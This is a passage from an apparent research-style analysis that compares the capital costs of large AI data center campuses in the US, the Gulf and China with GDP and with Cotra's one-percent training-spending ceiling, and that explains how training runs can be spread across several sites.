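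| Humain's target | Capital cost at the standard rate | Share of Saudi GDP | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 GW by 2030 | $72 billion | 5.2% | 0.22% |
| 3 GW by 2030 | $114 billion | 8.2% | 0.34% |
| 6 GW by 2034 | $228 billion | 16% | 0.69% |

All three rows describe a program of several sites. All the data centers in the kingdom, including those for ordinary cloud services, had a combined capacity of 467 megawatts in early 2026. Humain's lower target for 2030 is four times that.

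Humain's confirmed purchases are much smaller. Systems with AMD chips were running by August, according to TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). In October Humain announced up to 84 megawatts of Nvidia hardware, or about 27,000 chips according to EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026), with deliveries from late 2026 into 2027. At the standard rate, 84 megawatts would cost $3.2 billion, or 0.23 percent of Saudi GDP.

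In November, Humain signed loans of up to $667 million with Saudi Arabia's National Infrastructure Fund. Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026) breaks this down into up to $293 million for chips with about 25 megawatts of IT load and up to $373 million for substations, power lines and grid connections that could serve a full gigawatt. Servers and networking for 25 megawatts cost about $650 million at the standard rate, so the chip loan would pay for less than half of them.

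The second loan is weak evidence that Saudi Arabia will use the full gigawatt. Grid connections cost about 1 percent of the price of a gigawatt site and take a long time to build, so building them early makes sense even if Humain never finds the money for the rest. Nexithon Technologies interprets the loan as a bet that grid connections will become scarcer than chips, but their low cost and long construction time may be enough to explain it.

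Raising that money looks difficult. Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, has bought 49 percent of Humain, and the Public Investment Fund, the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, holds the other 51 percent. Arab News puts their contributions for future investment at 9.9 billion riyals ($2.6 billion). Humain also hopes to raise a $2.5 billion fund from other investors. If it gets all $5.1 billion and borrows twice that amount, roughly the proportion of debt used to finance the buildings at Abilene, it could pay for about 400 megawatts, a fifth of its lower target for 2030.

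Humain says the war hasn't delayed it, but Saudi Arabia's budget is tight. The IMF expects a deficit of 3.7 percent of GDP in 2026, about $51 billion, and has advised PIF to be more selective about its investments. One gigawatt at the standard rate would cost the equivalent of three quarters of that deficit.

### Why GDP can be the wrong comparison

In the Gulf, the host country often pays only part of a campus's cost, so dividing the full cost by the country's GDP can overstate its own spending.

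American companies may own much of the hardware. If they owned four fifths of the servers and networking in a 1-gigawatt Abu Dhabi site, matching the share of the reported chip quota that didn't go to G42, their stake would be worth $20.8 billion. Emirati owners would hold the remaining $17.2 billion, or 2.8 percent of UAE GDP, compared with 6.1 percent for the whole site. If an American company also bought a majority of G42, the Emirati share would shrink further without any change to the site.

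Many of the users will be abroad too. Middle East AI News says American cloud companies could use the Abu Dhabi campus to serve nearly half the world's population, who live within 3,200 kilometers of the UAE. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, presents AI services as a possible export, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026). In Saudi Arabia, 50 of the 84 megawatts in the October announcement are for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). The size of the home economy does little to limit a business with customers abroad, just as it doesn't limit how much oil a Gulf state can sell. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, describes a more domestic purpose for Stargate UAE, which is to give every Emirati government agency and business access to the most advanced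 models, and the site is large enough to serve both purposes.

GDP also measures a single year's output, while Gulf governments can draw on decades of savings. Hancock puts PIF's assets at $900 billion, about two thirds of Saudi GDP. Abu Dhabi's largest fund doesn't publish its total assets, so any comparison with the emirate's wealth is rough. The Federal Register rule values Emirati investment in the United States alone at over $1 trillion, or 1.6 times UAE GDP. It calls this direct investment, but a sum that large probably includes shares, bonds and perhaps money that investors have only pledged.

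The campuses cost a larger share of non-oil GDP than of total GDP, and the non-oil comparison is relevant because both governments want AI to reduce their dependence on oil. The table uses assumed non-oil shares of 75 percent for the UAE and 55 percent for Saudi Arabia, which are round numbers based on recent official statistics. The Saudi figure excludes government services. For state wealth, the table uses the $1 trillion for the UAE and PIF's $900 billion for Saudi Arabia.

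| Project | Capital cost | Share of GDP | Share of non-oil GDP | Share of state wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE, 1 GW | $38 billion | 6.1% | 8% | 4% |
| Abu Dhabi campus plan, 5 GW | $190 billion | 31% | 41% | 19% |
| Humain, 1.9 GW | $72 billion | 5.2% | 9% | 8% |
| Humain, 6 GW | $228 billion | 16% | 30% | 25% |

The Emirati plans look more affordable when compared with sovereign wealth instead of GDP, but the Saudi plans look less affordable, because the assets of Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund (PIF) are worth less than a year of the country's GDP. PIF also has many other commitments, and selling a quarter of its holdings to build data centers would be a very different decision from investing a year's oil windfall.

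Non-oil GDP is useful for judging how much these projects could change each economy, but it is a poor measure of ability to pay. Saudi Arabia's government relies on oil revenue to cover a deficit, before interest, equal to 22 percent of non-oil GDP. The best denominator for judging who can afford a cluster would be its owners' wealth and borrowing capacity. Those owners include American companies whose share of the costs is mostly unpublished, so GDP remains the easiest figure to use, although it is easily misread as a measure of ability to pay.

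### A ceiling based on the largest economy

Cotra's ceiling is one percent of the largest economy's GDP, wherever the training run takes place. That is $331 billion, equal to 53 percent of UAE GDP and 24 percent of Saudi GDP. If the ceiling were one percent of each country's own GDP, it would be $6.2 billion for the UAE and $13.9 billion for Saudi Arabia, enough to pay for 164 and 366 megawatts at the standard rate.

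The American ceiling of $331 billion seems reasonable for the Gulf too. It is meant as an upper limit on what anyone will spend, and small economies have less to spend in total even when they devote a larger share of GDP to AI. The entire Abu Dhabi campus would cost $190 billion to $265 billion, which is below the ceiling. Gulf developers also depend on American chips, so the US government can stop a cluster long before its owners run out of money.

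The one percent ceiling may not apply to the Gulf states, because it comes from two American projects, and a state with a small population, large savings and few people to persuade may accept a much higher share. Stargate UAE's first phase alone costs about one percent of UAE GDP, and the full gigawatt costs about 5 to 6 percent. PIF's assets are 2.7 times the $331 billion, so that fund alone could in principle pay for a run above the ceiling if it were willing to spend more than a third of its assets.

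That comparison weakens the case for the ceiling less than it seems to, because it uses the prices of whole sites. If a three-month run uses up an eighth of what the hardware cost, a run on one gigawatt would cost a little over $3 billion, or 0.5 percent of UAE GDP. The campus also isn't a national sacrifice in the way Apollo was, because American partners may pay for much of it and the owners expect customers to repay the rest.

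The Gulf projects therefore cast doubt on one percent as a general rule for how much countries will spend, but not on $331 billion as a dollar limit. They could challenge that limit if several funds and American companies pooled their money for one run. At present, however, Gulf companies are seeking outside money, with G42 considering selling a majority stake and Humain looking for investors to build its first few hundred megawatts.

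## The sites compared

In late November 2026, Colossus 2 was the most expensive AI site in operation, at about 0.14 percent of US GDP. The table compares it with the other main sites. Current costs cover only the parts already running. Costs are estimated at the standard rate, except the $250 billion for all of Hyperion, which Bloomberg reported. Shares are of US GDP unless the table names another country.

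| Site | First published price | What it covers | Cost, late 2026 | Share of GDP | Projected cost | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | $0.08 billion | Land and a warehouse | $47.3 billion | 0.14% | $58.0 billion, February 2027 | 0.18% |
| New Carlisle | $11 billion | Probably buildings only | $39.3 billion | 0.12% | $72.9 billion, March 2028 | 0.22% |
| Stargate Abilene | $3.4 billion | Two of eight buildings | $31.2 billion | 0.09% | No further growth | 0.09% |
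| Fairwater Wisconsin | $1 billion | Not stated | $14.0 billion | 0.04% | $85.7 billion, May 2028 | 0.26% |
| Hyperion, first phase | $10 billion | Not stated, but too low to include the chips | Not yet operating | – | $61.8 billion, January 2028 | 0.19% |
| Hyperion, full plan | $10 billion | As above | Not yet operating | – | $250 billion, perhaps 2036 | 0.76% |
| Stargate UAE | $10 billion or $30 billion | Buildings only, or the whole site | First 200 MW due in December | – | $37.9 billion, January 2028 | 6.1% of UAE GDP |
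| Humain's Riyadh campus | None | – | Not yet operating | – | $228 billion, no firm date | 16% of Saudi GDP |

The two Gulf projections are the least certain. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* relies on a satellite image taken in November 2025, before the war with Iran. The image showed two partly built buildings and no clear sign of others, and the site would need eight more to reach a gigawatt by January 2028. If the UAE spreads the remaining capacity across the country, as Reuters' sources expect, this site could stop at 200 megawatts.

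MEED Projects' *Humain* describes a 6-gigawatt campus that Humain plans about 130 kilometers east of Riyadh, divided into six plots of 1 gigawatt each. S&P Global puts the company's data centers near Riyadh and Dammam at a combined 6.6 gigawatts by 2034, so most of the program could end up in one place. The campus would cost the equivalent of 0.69 percent of US GDP, nearly as much as Hyperion. The Nvidia hardware that Humain announced in October would fill 1.4 percent of the campus's capacity.

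### From the first price to the full cost

The first price announced for a site usually excludes the chips. Computers make up about two thirds of the total cost at the standard rate, so adding them to a complete construction budget should multiply it by about 3.2. If the price grows by a much larger factor, the plan has probably expanded or the first price also excluded some construction costs.

| Site | Full planned cost ÷ first price | Cost with chips ÷ price of the same buildings |
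|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | $58.0 billion ÷ $0.08 billion ≈ 730 | – |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | $85.7 billion ÷ $1 billion ≈ 86 | $14.0 billion ÷ $3.3 billion ≈ 4.2 |
| Hyperion | $250 billion ÷ $10 billion = 25 | $61.8 billion ÷ $27 billion ≈ 2.3 |
| Stargate Abilene | $31.2 billion ÷ $3.4 billion ≈ 9.2 | $31.2 billion ÷ $15 billion ≈ 2.1 |
| New Carlisle | $72.9 billion ÷ $11 billion ≈ 6.6 | $39.3 billion ÷ $11 billion ≈ 3.6 |
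| Stargate UAE | $37.9 billion ÷ $30 billion ≈ 1.3 | $37.9 billion ÷ $10 billion ≈ 3.8 |

The middle column ranges from 1.3 to 730, mainly because companies announced small first stages and enlarged them later. The first price for Colossus 2 covered only land and a warehouse, so its ratio does not indicate a cost overrun.

Comparing the same buildings with and without chips narrows the range of ratios to between 2.1 and 4.2. The New Carlisle ratio is based on the assumption that Amazon's $11 billion covered roughly the 18 buildings now standing. Abilene and Hyperion, where outside investors financed a full construction budget, have the two lowest ratios. The higher ratios are based on announcements and press reports, whose figures may leave out some electrical equipment.

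Part of the difference comes from the standard rate, which seems too low for construction at Abilene and Hyperion. Using their actual building budgets raises their ratios to about 2.4 and 2.6, still below the others.

Informa Connect prices Stargate UAE's gigawatt at up to $10 billion, while Data Center Map's *Stargate UAE* gives more than $30 billion, in line with Reuters. Both could be right, because the lower figure is close to the standard construction cost and the higher one is close to the cost of a fully equipped site. The $30 billion figure is the only early price in the comparison that seems to include the computers.

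If an announced price doesn't mention chips, multiplying it by about three gives a reasonable first estimate of the full cost. The true figure could easily be a third higher or lower.

### How the projections have changed

The companies have mostly raised their plans, while Epoch AI has mostly moved its projections to later dates and slightly lower costs. In November 2025, Epoch AI predicted when five sites would pass one gigawatt of facility power. The table compares those dates with its later estimates, converted from IT power to facility power where necessary.

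| Site | Predicted date | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January 2026 | March 2026 |
| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | Between April and June 2026 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | March 2026, borderline | Finished in June 2026 at 0.76 to 0.89 GW |
| Meta Prometheus, Ohio | May 2026 | 0.81 to 0.95 GW in late November 2026 |
| Stargate Abilene | July 2026 | November 2026 |

All five forecasts were too early or too high, even though construction was well under way at every site. The three sites that passed a gigawatt did so two to four months late. Some later forecasts slipped too. In June 2026 Epoch AI expected New Carlisle to reach 818,000 H100-equivalents that month, but it now expects this in October. It also expected Prometheus to have about a million by October, but the late-November figure was 770,000.

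The cost projections have changed less. The projection for Fairwater Wisconsin fell by at least 14 percent between November 2025 and July 2026. Abilene's fell by 2 percent in October 2026, from $31.9 billion to $31.2 billion, when Epoch AI lowered its power estimate for the site.

Colossus 2 had 1.475 million H100-equivalents of computing capacity by late November, more than the 1.4 million Epoch AI had forecast for 2026. In August, Epoch AI listed no growth between June 2026 and February 2027, but about half of the expected increase in power had arrived by the end of November.

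Delays and revisions of this size matter less than whether a company builds the later phases at all.

### Owners, users and years of spending

| Site | Owner of the chips | Users | Work began | Years to reach the projected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor | February 2025 | 2.0 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | OpenAI | May 2024 | 2.4 |
| Stargate UAE | Probably G42 | OpenAI | June 2025 | 2.6 |
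| Hyperion, first phase | Meta | Meta | December 2024 | 3.0 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | Anthropic | February 2024 | 4.1 |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | Microsoft | Probably OpenAI and Microsoft | July 2023 | 4.8 |

Hyperion is the only site where one company owns the chips and plans to use all of them. Colossus 2 has the most users, including Cursor, which makes AI tools for programmers. New Carlisle and Abilene are each used entirely by one AI developer but equipped by another company.

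Unlike the company Cotra pictures, which raises the money for its own training run, Anthropic and OpenAI can use clusters worth $30 billion to $40 billion without first raising that much capital, because Amazon and Oracle buy the hardware and charge for its use. The maximum size of a cluster therefore depends heavily on the finances of the companies that own the chips.

The construction periods differ enough to change which site looks most expensive. Dividing the projected costs of Colossus 2 and Fairwater Wisconsin by their years of construction gives:

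Colossus 2: $58.0 billion ÷ 2.0 years ≈ $29 billion a year ≈ 0.09% of GDP

Fairwater Wisconsin: $85.7 billion ÷ 4.8 years ≈ $18 billion a year ≈ 0.05% of GDP

Colossus 2 should cost a third less than Fairwater in total but about 60 percent more per year. Both yearly averages understate spending in the busiest periods, because the chips arrive late in construction. Between early April and late November 2026, the estimated cost of the working part of Colossus 2 rose at a rate of about $45 billion a year. That is 0.14 percent of GDP, roughly a third of the Manhattan Project's peak share.

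### US investment as a whole

Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts US investment in data centers, computing hardware and networking at 1.4 percent of GDP in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7 percent. Spending on any single site did not come close to one percent of GDP.

Only part of the 1.4 percent is for AI. *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP* (Juniewicz, 2026) attributes about 0.8 percent of GDP to AI, out of a slightly higher total of about 1.5 percent. The AI part alone equals NASA's share at the peak of Apollo. At that quarter's GDP of roughly $32 trillion, it comes to about $255 billion a year. Average spending on Colossus 2 would be about a ninth of that.

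The split between AI and other computing is approximate. Epoch AI extends the 2015–2022 trend in spending on computers and counts all spending above it as AI. The resulting AI share is too high if businesses bought more ordinary computers than the trend implies, or too low if they cut back on them to pay for AI.

Company accounts give a larger number. *The Growth Impulse from the Data Center Boom* (Klein, 2026) puts the capital spending of Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle at about $150 billion in the same quarter, equivalent to about 2 percent of US output. That total includes data centers abroad and other assets such as Amazon's warehouses, so it doesn't measure US investment in AI.

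The projected costs of the five US sites, counting only Hyperion's first phase, total about $310 billion, or 0.94 percent of a year's GDP. Five of the country's largest AI sites, built over nearly five years, would therefore cost slightly less than Cotra's ceiling for the computation in one training run. With newer, more expensive chips, the total would probably exceed the ceiling.

### Huawei's Horinger site in China

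Huawei, China's biggest developer of AI chips, runs a data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates its cost at $6.4 billion for 170 megawatts of IT power. China's GDP is roughly $20 trillion at market exchange rates, so:

$6.4 billion ÷ $20 trillion ≈ 0.03%

Colossus 2 costs more than four times as large a share of US GDP as Horinger does of China's. The estimate for Horinger may be somewhat high because construction costs in China are about half the standard rate. Correcting for that lowers the cost to about $5.4 billion, which still rounds to 0.03 percent of China's GDP.

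Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* that Horinger has about 7 percent of Colossus 2's computing capacity. Epoch AI raised its figure for Colossus 2 later in November, which lowers the ratio to about 5.5 percent. Horinger has about 14 percent as much power as Colossus 2, so it gets 40 percent as much computing from each watt. At a flat price per watt, the same ratio applies to computing per dollar, though Huawei may pay much less for its own chips than the standard rate implies.

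Epoch AI projects that Horinger will reach 351 megawatts in early 2028, at a cost of $13.3 billion, or 0.07 percent of China's current GDP. A report of up to 50 buildings there is unconfirmed.

Another Inner Mongolian campus, possibly used by TikTok's owner, ByteDance, costs more than Horinger. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates its cost at $8.4 billion. The projected cost for the third quarter of 2027 is $26.5 billion, or 0.13 percent of Chinese GDP, close to Colossus 2's current share of US GDP. Yet the campus would have only 388,000 H100-equivalents, about a quarter of what Colossus 2 has now. Better chips would help more than extra money, but US export controls restrict them. Cottier and Bye also blame those controls for Huawei's lag behind Nvidia in chip performance and efficiency.

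## From the price of a cluster to the price of one training run

A cluster with 1.25 gigawatts of IT power, about the size of Colossus 2 in late November 2026, costs $47.5 billion at the standard rate, or 0.14 percent of US GDP. A three-month training run on every chip in it would cost about $2.5 billion, or 0.008 percent of GDP. The cluster costs 19 times as much as the run, so the distance to Cotra's ceiling depends mainly on whether one measures the cluster or the run.

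### Three months on a 1.25-gigawatt cluster

To price a run, one has to spread the purchase price of the equipment over the years it is used, which accountants call amortisation. In its 2023 study of training costs, Epoch AI multiplied the price of the chips by the fraction of their working life that a run took up. That left out the networking. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) added 23 percent for it, and electricity as well. For a whole site, the buildings have to go in too:

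Cost of a run = (chip cost ÷ chip life + building cost ÷ building life + yearly power and staff) × fraction of a year × share of the cluster used

"Chip cost" here means all the servers and networking, which account for $26 billion of the standard $38 billion per gigawatt. Suppose that they last four years and the buildings fifteen:

Chips: 1.25 × $26 billion ÷ 4 years ≈ $8.1 billion a year

Buildings: 1.25 × $12 billion ÷ 15 years = $1.0 billion a year

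Power and staff: 1.25 × $0.7 billion ≈ $0.9 billion a year

Run: ($8.1 billion + $1.0 billion + $0.9 billion) × ¼ × 1 = $2.5 billion

The $0.7 billion comes from Epoch AI's model, in which a typical one-gigawatt site costs $8.5 billion a year. Hardware and buildings account for about $7.8 billion of that, and the rest is mostly electricity. The power bill is about $590 million a year, assuming electricity costs 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, the computers draw 71 percent of their capacity on average, and cooling and other overheads add 14 percent to that. A training run probably draws more than 71 percent, but even running at full capacity would add less than $0.1 billion to its cost.

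Chips make up four fifths of the cost of a training run, so their working life affects that cost more than anything else about the site. The table changes one assumption at a time, except in the last row.

| Assumption | Cost of the run | Share of US GDP | Times below the one-percent line |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | $2.5 billion | 0.008% | 130 |
| Chips last two years | $4.5 billion | 0.014% | 73 |
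| Chips last seven years | $1.6 billion | 0.005% | 200 |
| The run takes six months | $5.0 billion | 0.015% | 66 |
| The run uses half the cluster | $1.3 billion | 0.004% | 260 |
| Investors earn 10 percent a year | $3.3 billion | 0.010% | 100 |
| Chips last two years and the run takes a full year | $18.1 billion | 0.055% | 18 |

Epoch AI assumed a two-year chip life in 2023, and it considers lives of up to seven years in its recent model. The 10 percent return is illustrative. The table includes it because the basic formula omits the return that lenders and shareholders expect on the $47.5 billion.

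At $10 billion a year, a run would have to occupy the whole cluster for 33 years before it cost one percent of GDP.

### What the same computing costs to rent

Rental prices give higher figures. Anthropic's lease at Colossus, scaled up to 1.25 gigawatts and down to three months, would come to $8.5 billion. OpenAI's payments for Abilene, scaled the same way, would come to $6.1 billion.

A third check uses the price of a single chip. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume $1.50 to $3.00 per hour for a chip of the H100's generation. Colossus 2 has the computing capacity of 1.475 million H100s, and three months is about 2,190 hours:

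1.475 million × 2,190 hours × $1.50 to $3.00 ≈ $4.8 billion to $9.7 billion

In all three checks, the price is two to four times the $2.5 billion from the formula. Part of the difference is the cluster owner's profit, which is why Epoch AI treats cloud prices as an upper bound on the cost of a run. The rent at Colossus also has to compensate SpaceX for the risk that Anthropic leaves with 90 days' notice.

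For a developer that owns no chips, though, the cost of a training run is the rent. At $4.8 billion to $9.7 billion, that is 0.015 to 0.029 percent of GDP, or roughly 1/70 to 1/35 of the ceiling.

### What Cotra's dollars buy

Whether these are the right numbers to compare with the ceiling depends on what Cotra meant by a dollar of computation. Her model converts dollars into operations by assuming that one dollar buys 4 × 10^17 operations in 2025 and that the price of an operation halves every two and a half years, so a dollar would have bought about 10^17 in 2020.

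That can be compared with the hardware of the time. A report on the brain's computing power from Coefficient Giving, as Open Philanthropy is now called, gives Nvidia's V100 chip a speed of about 10^14 operations per second and a price of about $10,000. According to *Transformative AI and Compute*, a series of posts that goes through Cotra's model, she assumed that chips achieve about a third of their top speed. To deliver 10^17 operations per dollar, the V100 would have to run for:

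10^17 × $10,000 ÷ (10^14 × ⅓) = 3 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 11 months

If Cotra had charged the chip's full price to a three-month training run, a dollar would have bought only a quarter as much computation. Her price must imply a working life of more than 11 months, because the $10,000 doesn't cover the server, the network or the electricity.

Cotra's dollar figures almost certainly cover computing by the hour rather than the purchase of whole machines. The arithmetic doesn't settle this, since a developer could in principle buy chips and spend a year or two on one run. Her reasons for expecting cheaper computation are better evidence. *Transformative AI and Compute* summarises one of them, which is that the amortised cost of chips should fall relative to the cost of powering them. Those two costs make up an hourly price.

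Her case for the one-percent figure is less consistent. Her precedents, the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program, were budgets for whole projects, and her spending path depends on how much capital a company could raise. *Transformative AI and Compute* describes the limit as one percent of GDP for up to five years, which would total about $1.7 trillion today. But the model limits a single run to one percent of one year's GDP.

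### The first reading: the run's own cost

If the ceiling applies to the amortised cost of a run, developers are very far below it. They are even further below it than the worked example suggests, because known runs are much smaller than the example's three months on all of Colossus 2.

Kaplan (2026) states in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. That total includes the reinforcement learning that follows the main stage of training, as backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform*. Vladimir Nesov notes in a reply to that post that the largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, could still have used more.

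Denain and Wu give a way to turn operations into dollars:

Cost = operations ÷ (top speed of a chip × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilization is the fraction of the top speed that the chips achieve in practice. For H100-class chips at 25 percent utilization and $2 an hour:

10^26 ÷ (9.89 × 10^14 × 0.25 × 3,600) × $2 ≈ $225 million

The $225 million estimate is 0.0007 percent of GDP, about 1/1,500 of the ceiling. The cost ranges from $120 million to $560 million across Denain and Wu's full range of prices and their range of utilization for ordinary training. Reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently, but even if the entire run had a utilization of 5 percent and each chip cost $3 an hour, the run would cost $1.7 billion, slightly more than 1/200 of the ceiling. Under the same assumptions as the $225 million estimate, Colossus 2 could finish 10^26 operations in about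 three days.

The costs of other training runs are consistent with this. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, which would cost around $400 million at typical rental rates. Anthropic told the writer Ethan Mollick that Claude Sonnet 3.7 cost a few tens of millions of dollars, according to a note by Mollick that the software developer Simon Willison quotes.

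A more recent model, GPT-6 Astra, may have cost more. If OpenAI had the use for three months of all six buildings then open at Abilene, the computing there cost about $1.2 billion by the formula. That would be about 1/270 of the one-percent line.

### The second reading: the price of the whole cluster

Before a developer can use a cluster for three months, somebody must commit the full $47.5 billion to build it. On this argument, that commitment is the test of how much people are willing to spend, so the ceiling is only seven times the cost of Colossus 2.

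In a model of how many large AI systems companies will train, Epoch AI defines investment in the largest run as the purchase price of the cluster's hardware. Berg and Ho likewise estimate the size of a national project's run from its total investment in computing.

The case for this reading gets stronger as runs grow. Suppose that someone did want to spend one percent of GDP, at amortised prices, on a three-month run:

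$331 billion × ($47.5 billion ÷ $2.5 billion) ≈ $6.3 trillion

The cluster would cost 19 percent of GDP. Stretching the run to a full year lowers the cluster's cost to $1.6 trillion, or nearly 5 percent of GDP, which is still about six times what the United States was investing in AI each year in early 2026. Unless the developer could spread the run across many existing clusters, investors would refuse to pay for a new one long before the cost of the run reached the ceiling. Most of the 130-fold gap on the first reading is therefore unusable.

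Renting doesn't remove the need for capital, because landlords want long commitments before they build. In *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, Kahn (2026) contrasts Anthropic's obligations to its suppliers with its customers' freedom to leave at any time. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Downing (2026) puts the company's chip contracts at about $800 billion, or 2.4 percent of a year's GDP. Smalera (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1*, also lists a reported off-balance-sheet chip lease of about $36 billion, roughly the price of the New Carlisle campus. The $800 billion pays for much more than one cluster, and Anthropic will also use those chips to serve customers.

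This is also the main objection to the second reading. Someone who finances a cluster buys years of computing that can train several models, serve users or be rented to other tenants, so the cluster's price is a poor measure of what anyone would risk on one model. If the model disappoints, the owner has lost three months of use and can still rent out the chips, as SpaceX does.

Forecasters who prefer the second reading also have to change the rest of Cotra's model, because her price per operation is for computing paid for by the hour. At that price, a three-month run on a cluster that costs $331 billion is worth about $17 billion. Multiplying $331 billion by her operations per dollar would therefore make the run 19 times too large. That error is a little over four doublings, or more than eight years of spending growth at the pace Cotra expected.

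### How much computing goes to final runs

Developers don't appear to use most of a cluster to train one model, although the published figures cover whole companies rather than single sites. If they did, the objection would be weaker.

| Company and period | Research and development | Final runs, as a share of R&D | Serving users |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $1.8 billion |
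| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | – |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | – |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | – | $2.7 billion |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | Most of $8.9 billion | – | Less than a third of $8.9 billion |

The final run produces the released model. Before that run, developers pay for smaller experiments, generating training data and models they never release. Denain and Wu compared the cost of final runs with total spending on R&D computing at OpenAI and at two Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, that published their accounts before going public. Final runs make up a higher share of that spending at MiniMax, but this depends heavily on its video models, and without them the share is about 12 percent.

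OpenAI's figures come from documents shown to investors before the year was over, and Epoch AI had to guess how the company spread its research costs over time. Epoch AI took Anthropic's 2025 figures from press reports of the company's own projections. Because chips sit idle more often during experiments, final runs probably account for a larger share of the operations than of the spending measured here.

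The 2026 figures are firmer because they come from Anthropic's filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission. The company's computing and infrastructure cost $8.945 billion in the first half of the year, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Downing reports that most of this spending went to R&D. Neither report gives the share spent on final training runs. More detail may follow, because Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how they allocate their computing.

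Final runs took about 7 percent of all the computing OpenAI paid for in 2024. If two thirds of Anthropic's computing in 2026 went to R&D, and final runs took 10 to 23 percent of that, they took 6 to 15 percent of its total. At these shares, a company with a cluster to itself would use it for the equivalent of three to eight weeks a year on the final runs of all its models. The worked example's three months for one model is therefore a high estimate. A site built mainly for training could spend more of its time on final runs, while Colossus 2 has outside tenants who may occupy two fifths of its chips.

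Cotra guessed that a whole project would cost 2 to 10 times as much as the final run. In these accounts, excluding salaries and data, MiniMax spent 4 times as much on R&D computing as on final runs, Z.ai 8 times as much and OpenAI 10 times as much.

R&D spending gives a figure between the two readings. It includes experiments, which are part of the price of a model because a developer pays for them only if it intends to train one. It excludes the computing that serves users, which revenue from those users covers. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic used two thirds of its computing for R&D and was spending about $12 billion a year on developing models. That is 0.04 percent of GDP, or 1/28 of the ceiling, and it covers every model the company was working on.

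## Training runs spread over several campuses

A developer can link several campuses to train one model with more hardware than any single campus contains, so the price of the largest site doesn't limit what a training run can cost. Google has trained models across several data centers, and Microsoft has built a long-distance network for that purpose. But no company has publicly documented a run that used two gigawatt-scale campuses at once.

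### How several sites train one model

A language model is a very long list of numbers called parameters. At each training step, the computers process a batch of text, measure how badly the model predicted it, and calculate the gradients, which are the changes to every parameter that would make the model do slightly better.

The simplest way to divide this work between sites is data parallelism, in which each site keeps a full copy of the model and processes its own part of the batch. The sites then exchange gradients, average them and apply the same change to every copy. *Agora* (2026) describes each step as a barrier that no copy can pass until all of them have exchanged gradients, which keeps the copies identical.

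The exchange is large because every parameter has its own gradient. For a model with 2 trillion parameters, at 2 bytes each:

2 trillion × 2 bytes = 4 terabytes = 32 terabits

32 terabits ÷ 100 terabits per second = 0.32 seconds one way

A 100-terabit link has half the capacity of MAREA, a cable under the Atlantic. The same exchange would take 53 minutes on a 10-gigabit business internet connection.

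If a step takes five seconds of computing and the chips sit idle during the 0.32-second exchange, training slows by about 6 percent. The slowdown would be smaller in practice, because a site can start sending some gradients while it is still calculating others.

Distance adds very little to the transfer time. Microsoft's Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Georgia are roughly 700 miles apart, according to GeekWire, and a signal in glass fiber covers the distance in about 6 milliseconds. Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft’s Fairwater Atlanta and the Rise of the Distributed AI Supercomputer* calls the delay on the long-distance link the main variable left to manage. With one exchange per step, the delay is less than a fiftieth of the transfer time. It would matter much more if the sites shared individual calculations, as chips in the same building do. A step with a thousand consecutive exchanges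 would lose more than five seconds to the delay, so developers keep that kind of sharing inside a site.

### Exchanging updates less often

DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication), a method Google researchers published in 2023, reduces the traffic by having sites exchange updates less often. Each site trains its own copy of the model for a set number of steps, often 30 or more, then calculates how far its parameters have moved since the last shared version. The sites average these differences and apply the average to the shared version as if it were one large gradient, with some momentum, so that part of the previous change carries over. Every site then resumes training from the result. With 30 five-second steps between exchanges, the 2-trillion-parameter model would need an average of only 0.2 terabits per second.

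The drift could make the model worse. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) compared DiLoCo with ordinary data parallelism on models of 35 million to 10 billion parameters. The table gives the difference in loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. A positive number means DiLoCo did worse.

| Parameters | Two copies | Four copies | Eight copies |
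|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | – |

The penalty shrinks as models grow, and with two copies it disappears. However, a small difference in loss can represent a lot of computing. In the curve that Charles and colleagues fitted for ordinary training, loss falls with the 0.0953 power of model size. Computing rises with the square of model size, because larger models also train on more text. The extra computing needed to make up a 1.1 percent penalty is therefore:

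1.011^(2 ÷ 0.0953) ≈ 1.26

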